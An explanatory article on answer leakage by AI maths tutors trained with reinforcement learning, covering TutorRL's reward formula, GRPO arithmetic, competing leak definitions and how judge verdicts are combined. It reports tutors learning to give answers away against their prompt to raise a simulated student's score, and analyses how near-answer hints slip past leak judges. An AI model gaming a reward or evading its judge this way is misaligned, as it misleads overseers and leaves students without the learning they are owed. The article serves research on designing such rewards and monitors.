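# Answer leakage by AI tutors trained with a penalty for revealing solutions

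## How a tutor is trained on a simulated student's success, and why it gives answers away

An AI tutor is a language model set up to help a student work through a problem in conversation. Ordinary chat models do this badly because their developers trained them to answer questions, and giving a student the answer often takes away the exercise. Researchers call it answer leakage, or just leakage, when a tutor supplies the answer, or other work meant for the student, before the student has done it. Research groups define leakage differently, and some count a strong hint as a leak while others don't.

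The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation starts. Developers can also train a model on transcripts of good tutoring, but few are public, and training on them tends to make the model worse at mathematics. A newer approach is reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The obvious thing to reward a tutor for is the student's success. Training takes many thousands of practice conversations, far more than real pupils could sit through, so a second language model plays the student. Nearly all the evidence on leakage under this kind of training comes from mathematics problems and simulated students.

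Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind, called TutorRL (PedagogicalRL in some papers), and described it in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*. They published one of the resulting models as eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B*, and its model card lists interactive maths tutoring among the recommended uses. A single practice conversation in TutorRL shows why training can push a tutor to give answers away.

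### One practice conversation

Each episode begins with a problem from BigMath, a large collection of multi-step mathematics problems. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues kept only problems that had a single numerical answer and that the student model solved in 1% to 60% of 64 tries. That left 10,000 problems for training and 500 for testing, most of them near the hard end of that range.

The tutor starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size from Meta. Training changes only the tutor. The student's internal weights are frozen, and it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next.

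Each conversation is randomly assigned one of two openings. Either the student presents an attempt, which may be right, wrong or partly right, or the tutor speaks first and asks for one. They then alternate for at most 16 turns in total, though the tutor can stop earlier by writing an end marker. The tutor's prompt contains the problem and an instruction never to reveal the answer, but not the answer itself, so the tutor has to solve the problem. The student's prompt mentions a test at the end and advises the student to cooperate because the teacher has more experience in maths.

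The student model then takes a post-test. It receives the whole conversation, including the tutor's messages, and is asked to write a complete solution to the same problem. It makes eight separate attempts, and a program compares each final number with the reference answer. The solve rate is the share of correct attempts. Researchers usually report the gain, which is this solve rate minus the student's solve rate before tutoring.

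The simulated student is frozen, meaning its weights don't change, so it cannot learn as a child does. Tutoring changes only the text in front of the student when the test begins. That text may contain an explanation the student can use or an answer it can copy. The grading program checks only the final number, so a correct answer scores the same either way.

### The reward

The conversation earns one number, computed after it ends:

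r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) · λ

The first term, r_sol, is the student's solve rate on the post-test. Six correct attempts out of eight make it 0.75.

The term r_ped records whether the tutoring was acceptable. Another language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reads the conversation twice under each of two sets of instructions. Under the first set, it acts as a leak judge and checks whether the tutor gave too much away. Under the second, it checks the tutor's manner, for instance whether the tutor talked too long or dominated the exchange. If all four readings result in acceptance, r_ped is 1, and otherwise it is 0.

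The designer picks the penalty weight, λ, before training. If every judge accepts, the bracket equals 0 and the tutor's reward is the full solve rate, but if any judge rejects, the bracket equals −1 and λ is subtracted from that rate. With λ at 0.5, a rejection lowers the reward for the conversation that earned 0.75 to 0.25. With λ at 0, the reward is the solve rate whatever the judges decide.

The reward also includes a few small terms for the form of the conversation. The tutor gains 0.1 for ending a conversation before the turn limit and loses 0.5 for a message that exceeds the length cap. These terms are meant to keep conversations tidy, but a tutor also earns the 0.1 if it states the answer and then ends the conversation.

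### Comparing eight conversations

A reward of 0.4 might be excellent on a problem the student almost never solves and poor on an easy one. TutorRL accounts for this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

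For every problem, the tutor and student hold eight separate conversations. They differ because both models choose their words partly at random. Each one gets its reward, and GRPO converts the eight rewards into eight scores, called advantages:

advantage = (reward − average of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight

Training then raises the probability of everything the tutor wrote in conversations with a positive advantage, and lowers it where the advantage is negative. The update doesn't train on the student's words. Every word the tutor wrote in a conversation gets the same credit, from the greeting to the sentence containing the answer, so it takes many conversations to distinguish the habits that go with high scores. Each round of training covers 16 problems and 128 conversations, and a full run makes around 300 updates. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues put the cost of a run at about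 $400.

In an invented example, the tutor gives honest but only mildly useful hints in six of the eight conversations about a problem, and the student then solves it in two out of eight attempts. In the other two conversations, the tutor states the correct answer, and the student then succeeds in seven out of eight.

| Conversation | Solve rate | Reward at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 0.5 | Reward at λ = 0.75 |
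|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints only, judges accept (six of these) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| States the answer, a judge rejects (two of these) | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

With no penalty, the average reward is about 0.41. The two conversations that gave the answer away get advantages of roughly +1.7, and the six others get roughly −0.6. The update therefore makes the tutor more likely to give answers away and less likely to hint, even though nothing was wrong with the hints.

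In the λ = 0.5 column, the penalty shrinks the lead of the telling conversations from 0.625 to 0.125, but the advantages stay at +1.7 and −0.6 because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. In a group this simple, a penalty that is slightly too small has no effect, while a slightly larger one reverses the direction of training. Real groups contain a spread of scores, which softens the jump, but the advantages still depend on how each score compares with the rest of the group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists a related bias of the method, which gives larger advantages on questions where nearly all attempts succeed, or nearly all fail, because the standard deviation is small.

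The same arithmetic can leave a tutor that already gives answers away with no correction. If it reveals the answer in all eight conversations and they all earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so nothing in that group pushes the tutor back towards teaching.

GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the sampled conversations, so it also matters that the tutor gives answers away early. The untrained Qwen tutor, with the prohibition in its prompt, leaked in 29% of the test conversations, according to the judge that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used for evaluation. That is a little over two conversations in every eight, so a typical group includes conversations with and without leaks from the start of training.

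### Why telling pays

On these problems, the student model alone gets about 25% right, and the untrained tutor model alone gets about 66%. If the tutor only solved each problem and stated its answer, and the student only copied it, the student's solve rate would rise to about 66%, a gain of 41 percentage points without any teaching.

That figure is a rough ceiling on what the student can gain by copying. A student could exceed it by ignoring bad answers and trusting good ones, and a tutor and student working together might solve problems that neither can solve alone. The 66% was measured before the tutor was trained, but it probably didn't change much. On MathTutorBench, a separate set of tests for tutoring models, the tutor's problem-solving accuracy was 0.87 before training and 0.86 after training without a penalty.

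The observed result is just below the ceiling. With λ at zero, the tutor raised the student's solve rate by 36 points and leaked the answer in nearly 90% of conversations, even though its prompt still forbade this. The tutor obeyed that instruction in about seven out of ten conversations before training and about one out of ten afterwards, because leaking earned more reward in group after group.

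In one of these conversations, which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print as a bad example, the tutor leaves little for the student to do. The problem asks for the sum of all values of x for which (x² − 5x + 5) raised to the power (x² + 4x − 60) equals 1. In its opening message, the tutor lists the three ways a power can equal 1, solves the resulting equations, adds up the valid values and puts the correct total, 3, in a box. The student then takes a test on the same problem with that message in view.

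Guiding a student to the right answer is much less certain than stating it. The tutor must still solve the problem, or at least see the next step, and the student must then carry out the steps correctly. If a solution takes three steps and the student gets each one right four times out of five, only about half the conversations reach the right answer. A tutor that states the answer avoids that risk. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) attributes the problem to a test in which the student faces the same problem with the tutor's words still in context, which makes stating the answer the easiest way to raise the reward. The paper's system, EDUARDO, tests the student on a different problem and hides the tutor's side of the conversation.

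The tutor can leak a wrong answer, because it never sees the reference answer. In another conversation from the TutorRL paper, the problem describes a pupil who means to press a calculator's squaring key but presses the square-root key, and the display reads 9. The student has to work out what it should have read. The pupil entered 81, so the answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor, from a run with λ at 0.75, tells the student that the original number must be 9², asks what 9² is, and then congratulates the student on 81 as the final answer. The paper presents this as an example of good guidance, but a student who trusted it would fail all eight attempts at the problem.

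Wrong answers of this sort earn the tutor no reward on the post-test, so the reward discourages leaking them even without a judge, and encourages only correct leaks. A leak judge and the post-test also measure different things, since a conversation can contain a leak and still leave the student worse off than before.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledged the gap between this reward and learning. They wrote that a real measure of learning would be a delayed test of whether students can transfer what they learned, and that nobody had yet checked their results with real students. The gain in solve rate is good evidence that the conversation contained something useful for answering one question, but weak evidence about what the student could do a week later. The copying arithmetic shows how much of the gain a tutor could produce without teaching.

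### The assistance dilemma

Forbidding all help would prevent leakage, but it would also prevent tutoring. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this trade-off the assistance dilemma in 2007. A tutor has to give enough help to get a student unstuck without doing the work the student needs to do to learn. They were reviewing experiments with Cognitive Tutors, school programs that check each step a student takes and offer hints on request, and they concluded that the right balance was still an open problem.

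Those programs also gave answers away. A typical hint sequence began with a general pointer, grew more specific with each request, and ended with a "bottom-out" hint that stated the answer. The last hint was meant for students who were stuck, but many others clicked straight through to it. Some Cognitive Tutors delayed the final hint to discourage this.

In that older software, students exploited the hints, but the hints stayed as written. With reinforcement learning, the tutor itself learns to give answers away. When a simulated student does better after receiving the answer, training makes the tutor offer it sooner the next time, without being asked.

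The same experiments also show the opposite failure. LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a tutoring model from Google, leaked answers in under 1% of the TutorRL test conversations and raised the student's solve rate by only 4 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspected that its training punishes leaking too heavily for it to help students who need more direct guidance. They may be right, but a student can also raise its solve rate by copying a leaked answer, so some of the gap between LearnLM and the leakier models must come from copying.

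The designer has to make three decisions, one for each part of the reward formula. The first is what to write down as a leak, because r_ped is only as good as the instructions the judge receives. The second is how heavily to penalize a leak, which means choosing λ and how to subtract the penalty. The third is what to test the student on, because r_sol creates the tutor's incentive to give answers away.

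## Deciding what counts as a leak and building the judge

A leak judge applies a written definition of a leak, and published definitions differ on whether ordinary tutoring counts as one. Some allow a tutor to say almost anything short of the final answer, while others count it as a leak if the tutor suggests factoring before the student has tried anything. The choice of definition determines which conversations lose reward during training and what a reported leakage rate means.

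### Definitions from narrow to broad

The narrowest rule counts a leak only when the correct answer appears word for word in the tutor's text. A 2025 study of AI feedback in several languages used a rule like this. Such a rule requires little judgement, and a text search can apply it. But the search misses "one half" when the answer key has 0.5, and if the answer is 4, it may flag a tutor that merely repeats a 4 from the problem.

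Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues told TutorRL's leak judge to reject a conversation if the tutor gives the full answer upfront, reveals all the key steps in one message without involving the student, or walks through the entire solution alone. The tutor may confirm correct reasoning, correct mistakes and explain a point in more detail if the student doesn't understand it. The prompt includes four short examples. In an acceptable one, a student asks how to integrate x·e^(2x), and the tutor asks which technique suits a product of functions. In an unacceptable one, a student asks for the limit of sin(5x)/x as x approaches 0, and the tutor replies that it is 5.

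Most of this wording ("upfront", "all", "entire") concerns timing and quantity. A tutor that gives away one important step in the middle of a real exchange breaks none of those rules. But the opening of the prompt also mentions solving key steps without involving the student, so a judge model could justify either verdict.

*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harmful tutoring in mathematics, physics and chemistry, counts a response as giving the answer away if it reveals the final answer or a key intermediate step from the reference solution. A response passes if it only prompts the student or describes the kind of step that comes next. By this measure, Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, gave answers away in 37.9% of its chemistry responses, and even the models with the lowest rates did so in 14% to 16% of responses.

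The same benchmark's list of harms also includes a much broader idea of a leak, called "cognitive offloading", which covers any ready-made reasoning that noticeably reduces the student's need to think. On the chemistry questions that Hazra and colleagues aimed at this group of harms, Qwen2.5-72B responded harmfully 66% of the time. The gap between 38% and 66% reflects more than the difference in definition, because the higher figure covers only questions meant to provoke such harms, includes related faults such as teaching steps without reasons, and comes from a different set of judges.

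All of the rules so far leave a loophole for equivalent forms of the answer. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI tutors treat students from different backgrounds equally well, explicitly counts these as leaks. If the answer is 24, a tutor that says "20 + 4" has leaked it. So has a tutor that states part of the answer or a key intermediate result. Repeating something the student has already worked out doesn't count, and neither does a hint about which direction to think in.

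Zhao and colleagues gave that rubric to human raters. They gave their judge model a different and far stricter prompt, which includes the instruction "when in doubt, choose 1", where 1 means a leak. Taken literally, this prompt counts almost any mention of maths by a maths tutor as a leak. A tutor leaks if it names the key concept or formula, does any part of a computation, or gives a hint so specific that only one next thought is possible. It is safe only if it echoes the student, asks a question with no subject matter in it, or gives general advice such as "try again".

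EDUARDO's rule is almost as broad, but it depends on what the student has done. The judge that Macina and colleagues used rejects a conversation if the tutor states the final answer in any form before the student has written it, or lays out the whole solution so that only arithmetic is left. It also rejects a conversation if the tutor names the key method, formula or substitution before the student has made any attempt. Phrasing the help as a question makes no difference, so "What do you get when you factor out x?" counts as telling the student to factor out x.

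Macina and colleagues took that last idea from research on mathematics classrooms, which separates "focusing" questions from "funnelling" ones. Focusing questions get students to explain their own thinking, while funnelling questions become narrower and narrower until the student only has to fill in a number.

After the student makes an attempt, the tutor may name the method or demonstrate on a different example. The tutor's instructions count a proposed method, a written step, a guess or a description of a dead end as an attempt, but not "how do I do this?" Demonstrating on a different example allows a worked analogue, which is a full solution to another problem with the same structure. EduFair-Bench's judge prompt lists worked analogues as leaks. The two strictest rules therefore contradict each other on a common teaching technique, and the order from narrow to broad is only approximate.

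### One dialogue under each rule

An invented example shows where the verdicts differ. The problem asks for the perimeter of a rectangle that has an area of 40 and is 3 units longer than it is wide. The width is 5, the length is 8 and the perimeter is 26.

The student doesn't know how to start, so the tutor suggests writing an equation for the area and factoring it. The student gets stuck at w² + 3w − 40 = 0. The tutor asks what they can conclude about w from (w + 8)(w − 5) = 0. From this the student finds a width of 5 and a length of 8, but hesitates over the perimeter. The tutor says it's 10 + 16 and asks what that comes to. The student answers 26, and the tutor confirms that the perimeter is 26.

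| Rule | Suggests factoring | Supplies the factored equation | Offers "10 + 16" | Confirms 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer word for word | Pass | Pass | Pass | Leak, in a plain text search |
| TutorRL | Pass | Probably pass | Probably pass | Pass |
| SafeTutors | Pass | Leak | Leak, if the reference solution has that line | Leak, if the judge reads this message alone |
| EduFair-Bench, rubric for people | Unclear | Leak | Leak | Pass |
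| EduFair-Bench, judge prompt | Leak | Leak | Leak | Pass |
| EDUARDO | Leak | Probably leak | Leak | Pass |

In this conversation the student set up an equation, read off two lengths and added two numbers. The tutor chose the method, did the factoring and set up the final sum. A judge with TutorRL's prompt would probably accept everything the tutor did, but one with EDUARDO's prompt would have at least two reasons to reject it.

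The text search flags only the confirmation, which is the one message that took no work away from the student. A judge that reads each message separately can make the same mistake, because it isn't shown that the student reached 26 first. SafeTutors avoids this by applying its leak measure only to single exchanges, but the problem would appear if somebody reused the prompt on longer dialogues.

Two cells in the table are uncertain because the rules are ambiguous. Under EduFair-Bench's rubric, a tutor may hint at the direction of reasoning, but raters are also supposed to look for any "concept" the student should have reached alone. Factoring could count as either. EDUARDO's list is strict about what the tutor says before the student makes an attempt, but vaguer about a step the tutor performs afterward. Supplying the factored equation probably fails because it leaves the student little to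 do except arithmetic.

The disagreement extends beyond invented cases. The TutorRL paper presents the calculator conversation as good guidance, but the conversation would probably fail under EDUARDO's rule because the tutor does the key step and leaves the student only 9² to work out.

### How strict the rule should be

The main complaint about broad rules is that they punish legitimate guidance. SHERPA, which describes a system that blocks leaking messages before the student sees them, makes this argument. In the rectangle example, many good teachers would suggest factoring to a student who didn't know where to start.

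The reward design makes the complaint more serious. The verdict is pass or fail, so an early suggestion to factor is penalised as much as stating that the answer is 26. If the post-test repeats the same problem, stating the answer also raises the student's score more than the hint does, so among the rejected conversations about a problem, training favours the ones that gave the most away. A broad rule helps only if some of the tutor's sampled conversations pass and still help the student.

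Broad rules also rely on words such as "key" and "trivial", and people can reasonably disagree about which step of a short problem is the key one. SafeTutors reduces the vagueness by tying its rule to the reference solution, but most problems can be solved in more than one way. In the rectangle problem, a tutor could call the average of the two sides m, write (m − 1.5)(m + 1.5) = 40, and say that m is 6.5. The perimeter is four times m, so the tutor has given away nearly everything, but a judge comparing its message with a reference solution that uses factoring might not find a matching step.

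A narrow rule that looks only for the final answer still lets the tutor do the student's thinking. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that their tutors trained with a low penalty often took shortcuts such as asking "2+3=?", a hint that leaves the student only one sum to do. Macina and colleagues instructed their tutor to have the student choose the method and the next step as well as do the calculations.

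Some evidence suggests that a tutor trained under a broad rule can still give useful responses. Macina and colleagues used 100 simulated tutoring scenarios based on real lessons to compare their largest tutor, which has 27 billion parameters, with the same model before training. Explanations fell from 18.5% of the tutor's moves to 3.9%, and supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, and requests for the student to justify something rose from 9.0% to 21.8%.

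This can't be attributed entirely to the rule, since EDUARDO also changed the test that produces the reward. Some of the lost explanations may also have been good ones. But the figures are evidence against the fear that a tutor trained under a strict rule can offer only empty encouragement.

On balance, the complaint about legitimate guidance is strongest against rules that ignore what the student has already tried. EDUARDO's exemption addresses much of it, because the tutor can still name the method after a student has made a real attempt. EduFair-Bench's judge prompt has no such exemption, so it would be a poor basis for a training penalty. A cautious prompt may still suit a benchmark that only compares how often a tutor leaks to different groups of students.

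A designer can also penalise conversations under one rule and record verdicts under several. In the rectangle conversation, the designer could then see from the broader verdicts that the tutor had taken over the method and the factoring, even if the training penalty applied only to the final answer.

### What the judge sees

After defining a leak, the designer has to choose what input to give the judge and what output to request. The four judges below are open models with 14 to 120 billion parameters.

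| | TutorRL | SafeTutors | EduFair-Bench | EDUARDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | DeepSeek-32B | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Correct answer supplied | No | Yes, with a full solution | Not listed among its inputs | Yes |
| Text it judges | Whole dialogue | One response | Each tutor message, with the dialogue for context | Whole dialogue |
| Evidence it must give | A written reason | A quotation or paraphrase | None | A quotation, if it rejects |
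| Readings for leakage | Two, and either can reject | One | One | Three, by majority |

TutorRL's printed leak prompt has a single slot, for the conversation, so the judge doesn't receive the correct answer, or the problem unless the tutor or student repeats it. This matters less for TutorRL's rule than it would for others, because a tutor explaining an entire solution is easy to spot without the correct answer. But it matters a lot for hints close to the answer. In the rectangle example, "10 + 16" is a giveaway only to a reader who knows, or can work out, that the question asks for the perimeter.

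A judge that has the correct answer can miss a leak when the tutor is wrong. The calculator tutor gave away 81 instead of 6,561, so a judge that looked only for the correct answer would find no leak. A judge without the correct answer might notice that the tutor had announced an answer and asked the student to repeat it.

EDUARDO covers this with a second judge that checks correctness. It rejects false statements by the tutor, wrong corrections, and student errors left unaddressed at the end. It also rejects what Macina and colleagues call dictated speech, where the tutor gets the student to repeat something the tutor supplied. The calculator tutor would fail for making false statements, whether or not the leak judge detected a leak.

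EDUARDO's tutor also reasons privately before each message, and the training program removes this reasoning before either judge reads the transcript. This is sensible, because the reasoning will often contain the answer, and a judge that read it could wrongly count it as a leak.

Leaks can be judged message by message, which shows where they happened, or over the whole dialogue, which can catch a tutor that reveals the solution in small pieces, none of which looks serious alone. A message-level judge can catch this too, but only if it is given the earlier conversation and tracks whether the tutor or the student stated each piece first.

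Leak rates per message and per conversation are also not directly comparable. Suppose a tutor leaks in 10% of its messages and sends eight messages in each conversation. If every message leaks in a few conversations and none leak in the rest, 10% of conversations contain a leak. If no conversation has more than one leak, 80% do. If each message has an independent 10% chance of leaking, about 57% do (1 − 0.9⁸).

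False alarms add up in the same way. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of honest messages will flag at least one message in about 15% of honest eight-message conversations. A 2% error rate is tolerable in a benchmark that reports the share of leaking messages, but it would be harmful in training if a single flagged message removed the reward for the whole conversation.

EDUARDO's judge must quote a tutor message to reject a conversation. A program can check that the quoted words occur in the transcript, and a person reviewing the verdict can go straight to them. The judge can accept a conversation without quoting anything, so the requirement should reduce false alarms more than missed leaks.

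SafeTutors accepts a paraphrase as evidence, which a text search can't verify. Its output format also puts the score before the evidence and reasoning. Language models generate text in order, so unless the model thinks before it starts its reply, it can only use the evidence to justify a score it has already given. TutorRL's format puts the reason first, so it can affect the verdict. EduFair-Bench's judge gives six labels in one response, with leakage fourth, and no reasons.

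### Combining several readings

A judge can give different verdicts on the same conversation, so designers often run it several times. How they combine the verdicts greatly affects whether subtle leaks are caught.

Suppose each reading by the judge independently has a 30% chance of flagging a particular leak. TutorRL runs its leak prompt twice and rejects the conversation if either reading flags a leak. Both readings miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so this rule catches the leak 51% of the time. EDUARDO uses the majority verdict of three readings. Exactly two flag the leak with probability 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.189, and all three do with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so this rule catches the leak 21.6% of the time, less often than a single reading would.

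| One reading flags the conversation | Either of two flags it | At least two of three flag it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 19% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 51% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 99% | 97.2% |

Taking a majority vote over several of the judge's readings makes it more likely to catch a leak that a single reading catches more than half the time, but less likely to catch one that a single reading catches less than half the time. Rejecting a reply when either of two readings finds a leak always raises the catch rate.

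Letting either of two readings reject a conversation also raises false alarms. If a single reading wrongly flags an honest conversation 5% of the time (the top row of the table), 9.8% of honest conversations fail under this rule, against 0.7% under a majority of three. In an invented batch of 1,000 conversations, suppose 100 contain a subtle leak that one reading catches 30% of the time. If either reading can reject, the judge catches about 51 of the leaks but also rejects about 88 of the 900 honest conversations, so most of the conversations it rejects are honest. The majority rule catches only about 22 leaks but rejects only about 7 honest conversations.

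Training depends on averages over many conversations, so the stricter rule can work better than the majority rule even though its signal is noisier. With a penalty of fixed size, the tutor receives on average 51% of the penalty for the subtle leak under the stricter rule and about 10% for an honest conversation, a difference of 41 points. Under the majority rule the figures are 21.6% and 0.7%, a difference of only 21 points, so the stricter rule discourages this leak more on average. For a blatant leak that each reading catches 90% of the time, the majority rule gives the larger difference, 96 points compared with 89. The best choice depends on which leaks the tutor is producing, and that changes during training.

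In TutorRL, the two readings for the tutor's manner can also raise false alarms. If each of the four readings independently flagged 5% of honest conversations by mistake, about 18.5% would be penalised. The style prompt tells the judge to reject long-winded or domineering tutors, unnatural dialogue, cut-off text and language switching. It probably catches some leaks by accident, since a full worked solution tends to be long. But switching languages incurs the same penalty as stating the answer, so a rising share of penalised conversations doesn't necessarily mean that leakage is rising.

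This arithmetic assumes that the judge has the same 30% chance of flagging each of these leaks. A 30% average can also come from a judge that always flags three of every ten leaks and never flags the other seven. In that case, extra readings change nothing, and either rule catches 30%. Real judges presumably fall in between. Repeated readings can smooth out random variation, but they can't catch leaks that the judge misses every time.

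Different models are more likely to have different blind spots. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues give this as their reason for using several judges, to keep the tutor from adapting to a single one, but in their experiments all four training verdicts came from the same model. Hazra and colleagues took a majority vote among three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, for their general harm labels, but relied on DeepSeek's model alone to measure giving answers away.

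### How well the judges agree with people

None of this shows how often the judges are right. Measuring that requires people to label some of the same conversations, and there is little evidence of this kind.

The TutorRL paper doesn't report how well its leak judge agrees with human raters. For testing, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues switched to a judge from another model family, Google's Gemma3-27B, so that the tutor wouldn't get credit for having learned the quirks of its training judge. This precaution is useful, but the test judge used the same leak prompt, so both judges will tend to allow any kind of help that the prompt allows.

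The EDUARDO paper reports no human labels either, although its rule requires finer distinctions. Its judge has to decide whether the student has made a real attempt, which step is the key one and whether a question gives that step away. Macina and colleagues likewise used a separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, for evaluation. Without human labels, neither paper can show how many of the rejected conversations a teacher would also have rejected.

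The human check in the SafeTutors paper covered harm in general, so it doesn't show how reliable the measure of giving answers away is. Two doctoral students with teaching experience labelled 900 single responses and 300 longer conversations as safe, unsafe or unsure. Hazra and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement. They don't make clear whether this figure compares the students with the judges or with each other.

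Of the four, only EduFair-Bench reports a figure for leakage itself. Three researchers in AI for education labelled 180 tutor messages from mathematics, physics and chemistry conversations. Their agreement with each other on leakage was 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's agreement with them was 0.87. The researchers agreed with each other less, at 0.81, on whether the tutor had broken the problem into steps for the student. With a detailed rubric and some practice, then, people can agree on leaks quite well, and a model can agree with them nearly as well.

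There are two reasons to be cautious about the 0.87. Zhao and colleagues refined the rubric over four workshops, using disagreements on 18 conversations that contained 180 tutor messages, apparently the same 180 behind the 0.87. They made the final labels after fixing the rubric's wording, but they had already fitted that wording to those conversations. The paper is also inconsistent, since its table gives 0.87 for leakage but its discussion lists leakage among the measures that reached at least 0.94.

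Oddly, the judge also agreed closely with the human raters even though its prompt was much stricter than their rubric. An example conversation in the paper, about the state between liquid and gas, may explain why. The tutor asks what happens to the boundary between the two as temperature and pressure rise. The prompt exempts only questions with no chemistry in them, and this one has plenty, yet both the judge and the human raters marked it as no leak. If this is typical, the judge was applying a milder standard than its prompt sets out, and another model given the same prompt could be a much harsher judge.

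The same conversation shows a weakness in the judge. At the end, the tutor asks whether the student can recall why the state is called "supercritical", then gives the reason in the next sentence. Both the judge and the raters marked a leak. But the judge also credited the tutor with setting the student a real task, and the raters didn't, because the student had nothing left to work out. Zhao and colleagues think the judge responded to the question mark and the phrase "can you recall". A judge that can mistake the form of a question for a real task is poorly suited to enforcing a rule like EDUARDO's, which requires looking past that form.

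Agreement on ordinary transcripts probably also overstates how accurate a judge will be when it is used in training. Zhao and colleagues' tutors weren't learning from the judge's verdicts, but a tutor in training is, and the leaks it is rewarded for most are the ones the judge misses.

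## Turning the verdict into a reward

Once a judge has flagged a leak, the training program has to penalize the tutor. TutorRL subtracts λ from the solve rate. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a "hard" version, in which a rejected dialogue earns −λ regardless of its solve rate. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores leakage separately and averages that score with seven others. *SHERPA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check that blocks answer-revealing messages before they reach the student.

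Any of these should discourage a tutor from announcing the answer. Near-answer hints, which leave the student only a trivial last step, are harder to deter because judges catch them less often.

### When a leak still pays

Suppose a style of help produces an average solve rate s, and the judges reject it with probability q. With a subtracted penalty, its average reward is

s − λq

Honest guidance has its own solve rate, s0, and its own chance of rejection, q0, because judges make mistakes. Guidance earns more than the leak when

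λ > (s − s0) ÷ (q − q0)

The numerator is the extra success from the leak, and the denominator is the extra risk of rejection. The formula assumes the judges reject the leak more often than they reject guidance. If they reject both equally often, no λ will deter the leak, and if they reject guidance more often, raising λ makes the leak more attractive.

The table applies this to three styles of help, with invented numbers.

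| Style of help | Solve rate | Chance of rejection | Reward at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest guidance | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Telling the answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | −1.90 |
| Near-answer hints | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The threshold is 0.45 ÷ 0.90 = 0.5 for telling and 0.40 ÷ 0.20 = 2.0 for near-answer hints. With any λ between the two, telling gets a lower reward than guidance, but near-answer hints still get the highest reward.

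Near-answers start to earn more reward than telling at a much lower λ, about 0.07, because they give up only 0.05 of the solve rate and avoid most of the rejections. So a small penalty is enough to change the kind of leak, but it takes a large penalty to remove the leak. If a tutor switched entirely from telling to near-answers, the judge's rejection rate would drop from 95% to 25%, which would look like a success even though the students would be doing hardly any more of the work.

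A better judge lowers the threshold too. If the judge caught 45% of near-answers instead of 25%, a λ of 1.0 would be enough. The threshold also depends on how readings are combined. If the 25% and 5% in the table are the chances that a single reading rejects the dialogue, and readings are independent, then letting either of two readings reject it lowers the near-answer threshold to about 1.2. Requiring a majority of three raises it to about 2.7, because most near-answers that get caught are rejected by only one of the three readings.

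λ also has an upper limit. A tutor that gives no useful help leaves the student at their unaided solve rate, say 0.25, and the judges might never reject it. Guidance earns a higher reward only while 0.50 − 0.05λ exceeds 0.25, so λ must be below 5. If the judges wrongly rejected 15% of honest dialogues, this limit would fall to about 1.7 and the near-answer threshold would rise to 4.0, so no single λ could both deter near-answers and keep guidance worthwhile. In TutorRL, a rejection for long-winded or unnatural style incurs the same penalty λ, so q0 should include those rejections too.

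### Discarding the solve rate

In the hard version, the reward is

r = r_sol if every judge accepts, and r = −λ otherwise

A rejected dialogue therefore loses λ and also whatever solve rate it achieved. The more a caught leak helped the student, the more it costs. The average reward becomes (1 − q)s − λq, and guidance wins when

λ > [(1 − q)s − (1 − q0)s0] ÷ (q − q0)

With the same invented numbers, near-answer hints keep an average solve rate of 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675, and guidance keeps 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. Dividing the difference of 0.20 by 0.20 gives a threshold of 1.0, half the value under subtraction. Telling has a negative threshold, so it earns less reward than guidance even at λ = 0.

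All rejected dialogues now receive the same reward, so training no longer favours the ones that revealed the most. But a dialogue rejected by mistake now loses all credit for good teaching.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained one tutor with the subtracted penalty and one with the hard version, both with λ at 1.0. With the subtracted penalty, leakage was 18.4% and the solve-rate gain was 24.7 points. With the hard version, leakage was 5.3%, but the gain fell to 12.6 points. When the hard version's tutor could reason privately before each message, leakage was 6.9% and the gain was 20.5 points. They report one result per setting, so the exact loss in student success is uncertain, but the drop in leakage is expected from the arithmetic.

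In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared similar options outside tutoring. They trained models to solve maths problems within a length limit, and the models learned to be brief first, becoming less accurate as they did. Cutting the weight on brevity to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many answers ran over the limit. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct changed behaviour more. With ordinary GRPO, this raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 50.2% to 53.3%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. The result supports making one reward conditional on another when adjusting the weight has too little effect. The comparison with tutoring is loose, though, because a leak judge misses some leaks, while a length check catches every overlong answer.

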